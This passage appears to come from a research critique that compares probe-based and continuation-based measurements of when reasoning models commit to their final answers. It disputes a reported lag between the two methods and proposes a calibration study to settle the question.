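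They get the lag by comparing their results with those of Boppana and colleagues. In their own experiments, free continuations met the readiness threshold 25% to 48% of the way through the trace on average. They give 20% to 30% as the corresponding figure for probes on MMLU. The comparison involves different models and different questions. The behavioural test also looks for the correct answer, while the probe predicts the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct.

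The source of the 20% to 30% figure is also unclear. Boppana and colleagues mainly report accuracy at each position, and on MMLU-Redux the probe for R1 was already accurate at the start. The figure may come from their early-exit results. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence saved 67.7% of the tokens, so it stopped about 32% of the way through on average. The abstract mentions savings of up to 80%, which would mean stopping 20% of the way through. But the stopping point depends on the chosen confidence threshold, and a lower one would have increased the lag.

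The behavioural figures have flaws too. Wang and Zhu report that 67% to 92% of problems met the threshold at the first cut, 10% of the way through. Even if only 67% did and the rest met it at the very end, the average point for meeting it would be about 40% of the way through. That is below the 48% they give for Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, so the two results can't both describe the same traces and threshold.

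Their cuts are also 10 points apart, so the lag is about as large as the gap between one cut and the next. In the run with finer cuts, free continuations were right about 90% of the time after 2% of the trace. If the problems that were ready at the 10% cut had already been ready at 2%, the average would fall by 5 to 7 points. That drop alone could remove a lag at the lower end of the claimed range.

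Free continuations can reach an answer before probes detect it, because they can do the reasoning that remains. Wang and Zhu overlook this when they argue that continuations can only lag because the hidden states must encode an answer before continuations can recover it. On the digit-counting task used by Xu and colleagues, probes couldn't predict the answer until the last digit. A model that counts reliably would still reach it in nearly every continuation from the start of the trace, so the continuations would be ahead of the probe by almost the whole trace.

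The two studies share one combination of model and benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, and it doesn't support the claimed lag either, because the behavioural test scored higher than the probe. At the 10% cut, 82% of Wang and Zhu's free continuations were correct, while Boppana and colleagues' probe matched the final answer only 50.74% of the time, averaged over the whole trace. The comparison is rough, because one study ran the model at medium effort and the other at high, and the probe had been trained on easier questions.

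Wang and Zhu leave a direct comparison on one model to future work, and no study published by November 2026 appears to have made it. Wang and colleagues come closest. They labelled each hidden state with the outcomes of 16 runs in which the model continued, and with the outcome when it stopped and answered at once. They measured how well their reader predicted each kind of outcome, but not the time between one becoming favourable and the other. Their models also reason in six hidden steps and write no trace, so it would be hard to convert that lag into a share of a text.

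The calibration study would supply the missing comparison by finding, for each trace, the first cut at which the probe gives the final answer a probability of at least 0.9 and the first cut at which at least 90% of a large batch of continuations end on that answer. The difference should be reported in tokens as well as percentages of trace length, since 10 points is about 70 tokens in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking traces on MATH-500 and almost 700 in its thinking traces on GPQA-Diamond. The spread matters as much as the average. If the probe is 30 points ahead on half the traces and 10 points behind on the rest, the average lag is 10 points, but subtracting 10 gives the wrong position for every trace.
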